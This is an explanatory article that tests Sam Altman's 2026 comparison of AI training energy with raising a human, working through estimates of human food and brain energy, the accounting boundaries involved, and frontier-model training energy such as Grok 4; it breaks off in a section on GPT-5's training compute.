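# Sam Altman's comparison of AI training with raising a human: the energy arithmetic

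## What Altman said and the units needed to test it

Artificial intelligence systems use electricity when companies train them and each time they answer a question. In February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, responded to criticism of that energy use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human". He said a person eats for about 20 years before becoming capable, and each person also depends on the about 100 billion people who came before. The remark spread widely, mostly as one or two sentences cut from a longer answer. Testing the comparison requires estimating the energy used in an upbringing and in a training run, and deciding what to count.

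### The interview

Altman was speaking in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit, at an "Express Adda", part of a series of public conversations run by the newspaper The Indian Express. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) names the questioner as Anant Goenka, executive director of the newspaper's parent group. Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), the newspaper group's recording of the event, advertises 40 rapid-fire questions in 50 minutes, and that pace may explain some of his loose phrasing.

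Business Today (2026) printed the fullest transcription of the exchange, though it dates the remarks to Saturday. Altman first called the claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water "totally insane". He then said concern about energy consumption was "fair", though "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI, and that the answer was to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. He replied to a claim attributed to Bill Gates, that one query uses as much energy as a full iPhone battery holds, by saying the true amount was "way, way, way less".

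Altman then turned to the comparison with people. He called it "always unfair" to compare "how much energy it takes to train an AI model" with "how much it costs a human to do one inference query". (Inference means running a finished model to get an answer; for a person, it just means answering a question.) *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of the audience laughed when he went on, "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Getting smart, he argued, takes a person about two decades and "all of the food you eat during that time". It also took the evolution of a hundred billion people, he said, who "learned not to get eaten by predators" and worked out science. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a human needs. Measured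 that way, he concluded, "probably AI has already caught up on an energy efficiency basis".

Other outlets quote Altman slightly differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed "get smart" to "become smart", and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* puts the eating "before that time" instead of during it. Neither change affects the argument, but Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* does affect it by omitting "probably", which turns a guess into an assertion. The whole conversation is on YouTube, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*, so anyone can check the wording.

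The accounts also disagree about what Goenka asked. Business Today places Altman's answer directly after the iPhone claim, which concerns a single query, whereas heise online describes a question about the energy used in training. If Business Today has the order right, nobody on stage had compared a training run with a human answer until Altman raised the comparison to reject it. He attributed it to unnamed "people".

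### Three claims in one answer

The answer contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

- The upbringing claim: raising a person to the point of being "smart" takes a lot of energy, which Altman described as 20 years of life and food.
- The evolution claim: the evolution and learning of all earlier people also went into producing that person, and so belongs in the account.
- The efficiency claim: the right test is the energy of one answer from a trained model against one answer from a trained human, and on that test AI has probably caught up.

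Altman's complaint about unfairness is reasonable, because the comparison he objected to sets the one-off energy used to train a model against the energy a human uses to answer a question. The comparison could be made fair by adding the human's training to the human side or by removing the model's training from the machine side. Altman suggested the first and then adopted the second. His claims about upbringing and evolution explain why the usual comparison is lopsided, but they play no part in the test he proposed, which leaves out training for both. The energy needed to raise a child therefore doesn't affect whether AI has caught up with humans in energy used per answer.

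Much of the coverage missed this. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) took him to mean that AI has caught up once human evolution is counted, which merges his claims about evolution and efficiency. The article also reproduces the X post that spread the clip. The post's caption quotes his words about training a model and training a human, but an ellipsis replaces the half-sentence between them about one human query. Without it, Altman seems to be comparing training a model with raising a human.

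Altman gave no figure for either, and he did not claim that one upbringing takes more energy than one training run or that training models is efficient. Outlook Business nevertheless ran the headline that AI training is "energy-efficient compared to the 20-year human learning cycle". The headline of Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, on Futurism, described Altman as complaining about how long people take and about their "wasteful food". Still, people will naturally compare the two totals when someone puts "train a human" next to "train an AI model", and the comparison is worth making, though Altman did not make it.

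The public reaction was mostly hostile. Gizmodo collected social media responses including "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman", and Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. In July 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still presenting the comparison as a defence of AI's growing energy footprint.

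### Training and inference

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. In training, computers run text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the words that follow, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, which for a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date of release) takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Development energy is the energy used by that run and by the experiments, failed runs and never-released models that precede it. The difference between the energy of the final run and the development energy can matter a good deal, and people who quote "the energy used to train" a model often don't make clear which they mean.

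Inference happens after training, when chips run the finished model to answer a user's message. One message and its answer make up a query, and the electricity used to process it is running energy. Training uses energy once per model, while running energy grows with every query. A popular model can therefore use more electricity answering queries than it used in training, even when each answer takes very little.

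People have no such clean break between training and use. They answer questions throughout childhood and keep learning after 20. Altman's "20 years" is a sensible convention for when human training ends, but choosing 16, or 28 for a surgeon, would give a different energy total from the same facts.

### Power, energy and kilocalories

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) in one hour. A watt is one joule per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so one watt-hour equals 3,600 joules. In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, about what the bulb uses in two minutes. A recent iPhone's battery holds roughly 13 Wh, nearly forty times as much, so by his own figure he had good reason to reject the battery claim.

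Larger amounts take the usual prefixes, each a thousand times the one before:

| Unit | Equal to | Roughly what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | a small electric heater running for an hour |
| megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1,000 kWh | a thousand such heaters running for an hour |
| gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1,000 MWh | the output of a large nuclear reactor in an hour |
| terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1,000 GWh | the output of that reactor in about six weeks |

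Power and energy are easy to confuse because companies usually describe data centres in megawatts or gigawatts, which are units of power. Calculating the total energy a data centre used also requires knowing how long it ran and how close it came to full load.

Food labels give energy in kilocalories (kcal), which many people call calories. One watt-hour equals 0.86 kcal, so a person who eats 2,000 kcal in a day takes in about 2,326 Wh, or 2.3 kWh. Averaged over 24 hours, that is 97 watts, about the power a 100-watt incandescent bulb draws.

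The conversion is exact, but a kilowatt-hour of food is not equivalent to a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Food energy includes only the chemical energy in what a person eats, not the diesel for the tractor, the gas used to make fertiliser, or the electricity for the refrigerator and stove. Electricity measured at a data centre's meter likewise excludes the energy lost in generating it. A gas or coal plant that turns 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity burns 2.5 kWh of fuel for each kilowatt-hour it sends out.

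To compare the two, analysts use primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, as fuel, sunlight or wind, before losses in power plants, farms and transport. The total still depends on what is counted. For a solar panel, one might count the sunlight that falls on it or only the electricity it produces, and the first number is several times the second. The difference is larger for food, because a field of wheat stores only a tiny part of the sunlight it receives, so a total that counts the sunlight is far larger than one that counts only the farmer's fuel.

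### The accounting boundary

All of these choices concern the accounting boundary, the rule for which energy to count. For a human upbringing, the narrowest plausible boundary includes only food. A wider one adds the fuel and electricity used to produce the food, and a still wider one adds home heating, the school building and car journeys. None of these totals is the true one, and in a rich country the widest is many times the narrowest. For the machine, one can count only the electricity the chips use during the final training run, or also include cooling, development energy, or the manufacture of the chips and the construction of the building.

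Whoever does the sum can get nearly any result unless they fix the boundary before working out the totals. A child's energy use looks very small if it includes only food, at 2.3 kWh a day, and is compared with a data centre's total including cooling, hardware and failed experiments. It looks much larger if it includes a share of a heated house and a family car, and the AI total covers only the electricity used by the chips. Both comparisons could use correct figures and still be worthless, because each counts a wider range of energy uses for one side than for the other.

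The boundary must fall in the same place for both sides, but where it belongs depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the question is how much energy it took for a certain ability to exist at all, both upbringing and training count. If the question is how much extra energy the world will use because somebody asks a chatbot today instead of a colleague, neither counts, because that energy has already been used. Even the colleague's lunch is doubtful under that rule, since she would have eaten it anyway. An upbringing produces one person, while a training run produces a model that answers millions of people, so anyone who wants a figure for energy per answer must work out an amortised share, meaning the part of the one-off energy use that falls to each answer.

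Altman moved the boundary of the comparison twice within a few sentences. "All of the food you eat" covers one person's first 20 years. The hundred billion ancestors extend the boundary to the whole history of the species, and the "fair" test then narrows it to a single answer. The widest boundary causes the most trouble because he applied it only to humans. Human beings designed the chips and wrote most of the text that models learn from, so Tom's Hardware asked whether the energy used in human evolution should count toward AI too, remarking that "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC," one of the first electronic computers.

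## The energy it takes to raise a person to the age of twenty

The quickest way to estimate the energy in "all of the food you eat" is to assume 2,000 kcal a day for 20 years, which comes to about 14.6 million kcal, or 17 MWh. Adding up energy needs year by year gives nearly the same total, even though they range from about 500 kcal a day for a month-old girl to about 3,400 for a boy of 17. The total changes a great deal only if the estimate counts just the brain's share or adds the energy used by farms, homes and the rest of the economy.

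### Food from birth to twenty

After a 2001 consultation with the World Health Organization and the United Nations University, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated how much energy healthy children need at each age. It based the estimates on measurements of the energy that 801 boys and 808 girls burned in daily life. Many of the studies had children drink doubly labelled water, which contains rare heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and breathed-out carbon dioxide. Researchers used the difference between the two rates to calculate how much carbon dioxide a child produced, and from that how much energy the child burned. Other studies recorded heart rate minute by minute, after calibrating it against each child's oxygen use.

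FAO then fitted a curve relating daily energy expenditure to body weight. For a boy who weighs *w* kilograms, daily expenditure in megajoules (millions of joules) is 1.298 + 0.265*w* − 0.0011*w*². A nine-year-old boy of 29.7 kg therefore burns 8.2 megajoules a day. His body also stores a small amount of energy as new tissue, which brings his daily requirement to 8.3 megajoules, or 2.3 kWh. FAO explains that over a long period, the energy people eat equals the energy they spend plus the energy that goes into growth, so expenditure can be used to estimate food intake.

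These figures run from the first birthday to the eighteenth. Global Health eLearning Center's *Energy (Calorie) Requirements of Infants, Children, and Adults* reproduces FAO's numbers for infants and adults, which fill in both ends. With moderate physical activity, and with weight held at its level for 17-year-olds during the last two years, the sum is:

| Age | Boys (MWh) | Girls (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
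| Birth to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 to 12 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 12 to 18 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 18 to 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Total, before rounding | 18.1 | 15.4 |

The average of the two totals is 16.7 MWh, within 2% of the crude figure. Small children eat much less than 2,000 kcal a day and teenagers mostly eat more, and the differences roughly cancel over 20 years.

More than half of the energy is used after turning 12, so the total depends more on the age at which an upbringing ends than on anything in infancy. Stopping the count at 16 would reduce the total by 5.4 MWh for boys and 4.1 MWh for girls. Continuing to 28, for someone training as a surgeon, would add about 10 MWh for a man and 8 MWh for a woman.

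Physical activity changes the total less. From age six, FAO subtracts 15% for groups of children who sit for much of the day and get about by car, and adds 15% for groups who walk long distances or do heavy chores. Applying those adjustments up to age 18 gives totals from 13.8 MWh for inactive girls to 20.0 MWh for very active boys. Individuals vary more than groups do. In the studies FAO used, the standard deviation of children's daily energy expenditure was typically about 19% of the mean.

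The estimate also changed little when FAO changed its method. FAO's previous figures, from 1985, were based on records of what younger children ate and estimates of how older ones spent their time. The newer figures are nearly a fifth lower for children under seven and 12% higher from the age of 12, but the totals for ages 1 to 18 differ by only about 1%.

Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course*, pooled doubly labelled water measurements of 6,421 people in 29 countries, aged from eight days to 95 years. After adjusting for body size and fat, they found that one-year-olds burn nearly 50% more energy than adult metabolism would predict for their size. The excess shrinks steadily and disappears at about age 20.5. Scaling down an adult's food by body size would therefore underestimate a child's. The result also gives Altman's 20 years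 some support from physiology, although the age at which metabolism settles need not be the age at which people become capable.

The 17 MWh figure is based on energy requirements and is probably a little low for a well-fed child in a rich country. FAO notes that sedentary children often eat more than they need, and families throw food away.

### The brain alone

One could count only the brain's energy, since the brain does the thinking that is being compared with AI. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) gives an adult brain's power use as about 20 W. At that rate, a brain uses 3.5 MWh over 20 years, about a fifth of the energy in the person's food.

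The brain's energy use changes as a child grows, rather than staying at 20 W. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) calculates how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, the brain uses from birth to adulthood. It combines existing PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer to measure how fast tissue takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which measure brain size. At birth, the brain used 52.5% of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8% in girls. These shares peaked in childhood at 66.3% and 65.0%, when the brain accounted for about 43% of all the energy a child needs in a day, including for physical activity.

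The timing of the peak was a surprise, because an older estimate would put it at birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* repeats that estimate, in which the brain uses 87% of resting energy in a newborn and 44% at the age of five.

*Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022), a later study from Kuzawa's group, gives the 2014 peak as 167 grams of glucose a day for boys and 146 for girls, at age 5.2 years. That is about twice what an adult brain uses. At roughly 15.6 kilojoules per gram, a five-year-old's brain runs at about 30 W in boys and 26 W in girls. If consumption rises in a straight line from birth to the peak, then falls in a straight line to half the peak at age 20, the total is about 3.8 MWh for boys and 3.4 MWh for girls. The flat 20 W figure is therefore wrong at almost every age but gives about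 the right total.

The height of the peak is less certain than these decimals suggest. PET is too risky to use on children for research alone, as Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid’s energy* explains, so Kuzawa's team had to use existing scans. Aronoff and colleagues checked the result by measuring blood flow to the brain with MRI in 82 people, 42 of them aged 12 or under. They found a peak at 5.6 years, which they converted to 143 grams of glucose a day. They warn that the childhood peak in the brain's oxygen use could be as much as 30% smaller than the peak in its glucose use, and that ultrasound studies show a much weaker rise. A lower peak would reduce the 20-year total, probably to nearer 3 MWh than 4.

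### Whether learning uses energy of its own

Most of the energy counted as a person's "training" goes into staying alive rather than learning. In FAO's figures, basal metabolism, the energy a body burns at complete rest, makes up 58% of total energy requirements for boys and 60% for girls between the ages of 1 and 18. Less than 1% is stored in new tissue. Nearly all of the rest is used for moving about and digesting food, and a child would need it with or without school.

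Hard thinking adds very little to this. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar, who found that a brain uses only 5% more energy on a demanding task than at rest. If a child did demanding mental work nonstop for 20 years, the extra energy would be about 0.17 MWh, or 1% of the energy in the child's food.

But that 5% is the difference between a busy brain and an idle one, and an idle brain may still use energy to maintain its ability to learn. Simon's *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers* explains Kuzawa's view that the peak at age five does not come from brain growth, which is nearly complete by then. Children maintain many more connections between nerve cells (synapses) than adults do, and Kuzawa thinks these extra connections support their rapid learning. They use energy all day, so comparing the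 brain during a task with the brain at rest would miss it. A rough estimate of this energy is the amount a child's brain uses above the adult level. On the same straight lines as before, that excess is 1.1 to 1.2 MWh over 20 years, or about 7% of the energy in the food. Some of it may have nothing to do with learning, so 7% is a generous estimate.

Experiments on fruit flies have come closest to measuring the energy needed to form a single memory. Girard and colleagues reviewed work in which flies learned to associate a smell with a shock and then received no more food. The trained flies starved to death about 4.5 hours sooner than the others. A fly normally burns energy at about 7 millionths of a watt, so it would use 0.11 joules in that time, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. A second method, based on the extra sugar water that flies drink after learning, gave 0.04 joules,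 with an even wider spread. Assuming that the memory holds about 10 bits of information, Girard and colleagues estimated roughly 0.01 joules per bit. A solid-state drive uses about half a billionth of a joule to write a bit.

The fly figure shouldn't be scaled up to people, because nobody knows how much energy a human brain uses to store a bit. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates from the number of synapses that a human brain can hold at least 59 terabytes. Filling that at the fly's energy per bit would take 1,300 MWh, nearly 80 times the energy in all the food a person eats by the age of 20. Either human memory uses far less energy per bit, or people fill only a small fraction of the capacity.

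Olin-Ammentorp nevertheless counts the whole body's energy use, about 100 W, toward learning, because the entire body may help gather the signals a person learns from, as when a toddler learns what "hot" means by touching something. Over 20 years, 100 W adds up to 17.5 MWh, close to the total from FAO's tables. Kuzawa's work gives another reason to count the body's upkeep. Children's bodies grow most slowly in the years when their brains use the most energy, and Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) describes slow growth as an evolved way to "free up fuel for our expensive, busy childhood brains". If childhood became so long because learning takes so much energy, then the food that sustains a long childhood is partly energy required for learning, even though little of it powers learning directly.

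The right figure depends on what is being measured. The energy a child would save by never learning anything is about 1 MWh or less. But producing a capable 20-year-old requires keeping a person alive for 20 years, so that figure includes all of the food they eat. The second figure is closer to what people mean by raising someone, and to what Altman said.

### Pregnancy, milk and the fuel behind the food

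The energy it takes to raise a person includes the mother's pregnancy. *Energy requirements during pregnancy and lactation* puts the total energy a pregnancy takes at 321 to 325 megajoules, or 0.09 MWh. A newer, lower estimate is about 50,000 kcal, or 0.06 MWh. Live Science's *How many extra calories does a person need during pregnancy?* reports that 4% of that goes directly into growing the cells of the fetus, and most of the rest supports the mother's changing body.

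Most of the energy a mother uses for breastfeeding goes to the baby, whose needs are already included in the 17 MWh. Exclusive breastfeeding takes 2.62 megajoules a day (about 626 kcal), or 0.13 MWh over the first six months. During that time, boys need an average of 583 kcal a day and girls 540. Only the difference, which is the energy the mother uses to make the milk, should be added to the total, and it comes to less than 0.02 MWh. Pregnancy and breastfeeding together therefore raise the total by about 0.1 MWh, or less than 1%.

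The fuel used to grow, process, transport and cook the food makes a much larger difference. Meat takes more fuel than bread because animals eat crops that also take fuel to grow. The fuel used per unit of food eaten depends on diet, country, and whether the count includes home cooking and wasted food.

Each extra unit of fuel used per unit of food energy adds 16.7 MWh to an upbringing. If a rich country uses five units, which is an assumed round number, the food and the fuel behind it total about 100 MWh. At ten units, the total is about 185 MWh. The higher ratio would mean about 8 MWh of fuel a year for the average young person, a tenth of all the energy the United States uses per head. That is believable for the food industry and home kitchens combined. A ratio of 50, however, would leave only half the country's energy for everything else.

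### Everything a society uses

The widest boundary counts all the energy a country uses, divided by its population. The research group Epoch AI compares AI training with this measure, putting American consumption at 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year and the population at 340 million. A British thermal unit is about 0.293 Wh, so each American accounts for about 81 MWh a year. That is a continuous 9 kW, nearly a hundred times the power of a 2,000 kcal daily diet. Over 20 years it comes to about 1,600 MWh.

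This is primary energy, and it includes much that has little to do with children, such as office towers, freight, the armed forces, factories that make goods for export, and the data centres that train and run AI. It leaves out the energy that other countries used to make America's imports. It also leaves out food, because energy statistics count fuel and power, but including food would add only 1%.

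The 1,600 MWh figure is an average share of national energy use, and having a child does not raise the country's use by that much. The child lives in a house the family already heated and shares car trips they would have made anyway. A child does add some energy use, such as through a bigger flat, more laundry and more flights, but the amount can't be worked out from a national total. The figure is best understood as the energy behind the whole way of life in which an American grows up.

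Much of this total depends on how people live. If people in a low-income country use 5 MWh a head each year, including firewood (again a round assumption), raising a person to the age of twenty takes 100 MWh, a sixteenth of the American figure. Food energy hardly differs, and may even be higher in the low-income country. FAO found that children in rural parts of developing countries burn about 10% more energy than children in cities or industrialised countries at the ages of five to nine, and 25% more at 15 to 19, because they do more physical work. Energy use per head is a poor measure of what it takes to "train" a person, because it mostly tracks wealth and technology, and the American is not sixteen times better educated.

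### Parents and teachers

In a consistent method, the energy shares of all the people in a society must add up to the energy that the society used. Adding the energy of the adults who raise a child to the child's share would count it twice, because it is already in the adults' own shares.

Energy use per head passes the test because it gives every person one equal share. A child's 1,600 MWh already includes 20 years of that child's share of the energy for heating schools and lighting hospitals. Adding both parents' shares for the same 20 years would triple the total to about 4,900 MWh and fail the test, because the parents' energy would be counted once for them and again for each child.

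The alternative is to count the energy adults use while caring for or teaching a child toward the child's total instead of their own. If parents give a child four hours a day between them, averaged over the 20 years, and an adult body runs at 100 W, this adds about 2.9 MWh of food energy to the child's total. A teacher who spends 1,200 hours a year with a class of 25 adds much less, about 0.06 MWh per pupil over 13 years of school. This method is legitimate as long as it subtracts the same amounts from the adults' totals and counts the engineers' food toward the machine's total on the same terms. It still assumes that the adults' food is part of the energy needed to raise the child, although parents and teachers would have eaten anyway. Counting the parents' own upbringings as well would mean including their parents' upbringings too, and so on back through Altman's hundred billion ancestors.

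### From 3.5 to 1,600 MWh

Altman's phrase "all of the food you eat during that time" matches the second row of the table below, about 17 MWh. His mention of two decades of life could suggest that he meant other energy use too, but food is the only energy he named. The two rows that depend on assumed figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the boundary includes | Energy from birth to 20 | What it leaves out |
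|---|---|---|
| The brain alone, at 20 W | about 3.5 MWh | the body that keeps the brain alive and supplies its experience |
| All food eaten | about 17 MWh (girls 15.4, boys 18.1) | the mother's extra food; all fuel and electricity |
| Food, pregnancy and breastfeeding | about 17 MWh (0.1 more) | all fuel and electricity |
| Food and the fuel used to supply it, at an assumed 5 to 10 units per unit eaten | about 100 to 185 MWh | housing, schools, transport, health care |
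| All energy use per head in a low-income country, at an assumed 5 MWh a year | about 100 MWh | the food itself; energy used abroad to make imports |
| All energy use per head in the United States | about 1,600 MWh | the food itself; energy used abroad to make imports |

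## The energy it takes to train a frontier model

The most detailed public estimate of a frontier model's training energy is Epoch AI's figure of about 310 GWh for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate covers only the final training run and is based on vague statements by xAI. The total, including the experiments done to develop the model, probably exceeds 1 TWh. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the frontier models of 2026.

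### From chip-hours to electricity

AI companies rarely publish meter readings, so outsiders usually start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A thousand GPUs running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. The rest is multiplication:

energy = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × other hardware × cooling and power losses × average load

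"Other hardware" means the ordinary processors, storage and network switches that GPUs need. The factor for cooling and power losses is the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, so a value of 1.2 adds 20%. The calculation includes average load because the equipment seldom draws its maximum power.

If a company keeps its chip-hours secret too, outsiders can estimate them from the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications, in the run. They divide that number by how many a chip can do in an hour at top speed, then adjust for the fraction of top speed the chip reached. They have to guess that fraction, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

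Even when a developer publishes its chip-hours, estimates of the energy used can vary widely with the other factors assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for its model DeepSeek-V3. *Position* (2026) multiplies this by 0.7 kW per chip, an assumed average load of 50%, and 1.1 for cooling, and gets 1.07 GWh. This leaves out the power used by the rest of the server. With the factors Epoch AI uses for Grok 4, the same chip-hours give 3.6 GWh, more than three times as much.

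### The Grok 4 calculation

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws at most 0.7 kW. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at full power | 246 million hours × 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other hardware | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power losses | × 1.2 | 419 GWh |
| Average load | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

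Epoch AI states the result as 310 GWh.

The two overhead factors multiply to 2.44. A separate Epoch AI calculation, based on Nvidia's specifications for its newer GB200 systems, gives some support for that total. It arrives at 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which also multiply to 2.44. The match is partly luck, because the two calculations divide the overhead differently and the 1.4 describes a data centre at its peak. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) used a total of 2.09 for a group of open models called Olmo 3. At that value, Grok 4 would come to 270 GWh.

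The same study measured the power of individual H100s, which provides a check on the average load. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, chips training the larger Olmo 3 model averaged about 650 W, or 93% of their maximum. During post-training, the later stages that shape how a model answers, chips training its reasoning version averaged about 490 W, or 70%. If xAI's equipment ran at 70% to 93% of its maximum power, the Grok 4 total would be about 290 to 390 GWh.

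The number of chip-hours is the least certain input. Epoch AI estimated it from known details of the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the number is quite uncertain. The energy estimate is proportional to the chip-hours, so if the true number of chip-hours was half the estimate, the energy was also half.

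Epoch AI estimates that the training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which allows a rough check on the energy figure. To do that much arithmetic in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to reach 57% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, or 29% with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The 16-bit figure is high. At 35% with 16-bit numbers, the run would have needed about 400 million chip-hours and 510 GWh. This check isn't independent, since the FLOP and chip-hour figures both come largely from the same statements by xAI, but it shows that the energy could be higher as well as lower.

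Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000. At the 0.49 kg per kWh that Epoch AI assumed for gas power, the lower figure would imply about 150 GWh, though Stanford may have assumed a cleaner power supply, which could explain some of the gap. A range of 150 to 500 GWh seems fair.

All of these figures are for electricity. xAI appears to have powered the data centre mainly with mobile gas turbines, and at an assumed efficiency of 40%, generating 310 GWh takes 775 GWh of gas. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) equates the training run with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. That works if each American accounts for about 81 MWh a year, but that figure is for primary energy, which includes the fuel burned to generate electricity. Counting the run's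 gas as well raises the town's population to about 9,600.

### Estimates from GPT-3 to 2026

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 433 MWh for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The two models are almost the same size, with 175 and 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet GPT-3 took about three times as much energy. BLOOM's developers had newer chips, which probably explains part of the difference. Bahi and colleagues caution that both figures are published estimates and that the methods behind such figures vary.

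Training Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in 2023, took around 500 MWh, according to *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026), which repeats the figure from earlier work. A widely repeated outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, is about 50 GWh, a hundred times as much. *Position* instead cites an estimate of GPT-4's emissions, 11,520 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At an assumed 0.4 kg per kWh, roughly the American average, that would be 29 GWh. Both estimates put GPT-4's training in the tens of gigawatt-hours, but they don't support a more precise figure.

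Morrison and colleagues note that Meta's technical reports on its Llama models did include electricity and emissions for the final training runs, but assumed that every chip drew full power throughout. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* puts emissions for the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, at about 8,930 tons. At the same assumed 0.4 kg per kWh, that is about 22 GWh. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, took somewhere between 1 and 4 GWh, so a newer model doesn't always take more energy to train.

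A good figure for 2026 comes from Apertus 1.5, a model well behind the frontier that the Swiss AI Initiative trained on a public supercomputer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million chip-hours for the logged training runs. At an assumed 560 W per module, that is 1.1 GWh, excluding cooling and post-training. The developers kept this low by continuing to train Apertus 1.0, which had already taken about 5 GWh. Whether the new model's total should include those 5 GWh depends on where one draws the boundary, much like whether a child's total should include a parent's upbringing.

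Nothing similar seems to exist for the frontier models of 2026. *AI energy use*, the page where Epoch AI collects its work on the subject, shows no estimate for a particular 2026 model among its latest items. Ostrovsky's overview, updated in July 2026, still used Grok 4 as its example. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though companies may well have completed larger ones without saying so.

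Companies disclose so little that even the amount of computation used in training is often a guess. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" because it inferred the number from the likely scale of related models. The estimate ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an energy estimate based on it would have a fourfold uncertainty even before accounting for cooling.

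Developers of open models aren't much more forthcoming. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 5.6% came with a training emissions figure, and 3.4% with the number of hours training took. Across the site's more than 2.1 million repositories, fewer than 0.2% included emissions or energy figures. A smaller audit in *Position* found an energy figure for one of ten model releases.

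### How fast training power is growing

Epoch AI finds that the power used by frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 each year, and that the largest runs now draw more than 100 MW. The Grok 4 estimate of 310 GWh is consistent with this, since it implies an average of 129 MW if training took 100 days.

Three other trends determine the growth in power. The computation used in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which spreads the computation over more time. Dividing 4.5, the midpoint of the range for computation, by 1.4 for the chips and again by 1.4 for the longer runs gives 2.3, close to the observed growth in power.

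Energy grows faster than power, because spreading a run over more time lowers the power it needs but not the total energy. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 only once gives energy growth of about 3.2 times a year. If energy use has grown at that rate since Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 1 TWh. That figure is extrapolated from one uncertain estimate, and no company has confirmed a run of that size.

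Growth has been slower over a longer period. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that the power of the largest run has risen about twentyfold since GPT-3, an average factor of 1.65 a year over six years. GPT-3 may have been unusually large for its time. The chart may also be missing the most recent records, because Epoch AI has power estimates for fewer models than it has compute estimates for.

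Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. At the low end, a 100-day run would use 9.6 TWh, about 30 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether utilities could supply that much power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly wrote in a statement on electricity prices that training one frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power".

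Data centres are already approaching that scale. Epoch AI estimated that one site had at least 830 MW of GPU servers in June 2026. But a training run may use only part of a site's capacity, because the owner can divide the chips among many experiments or use them to answer queries.

### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's

OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

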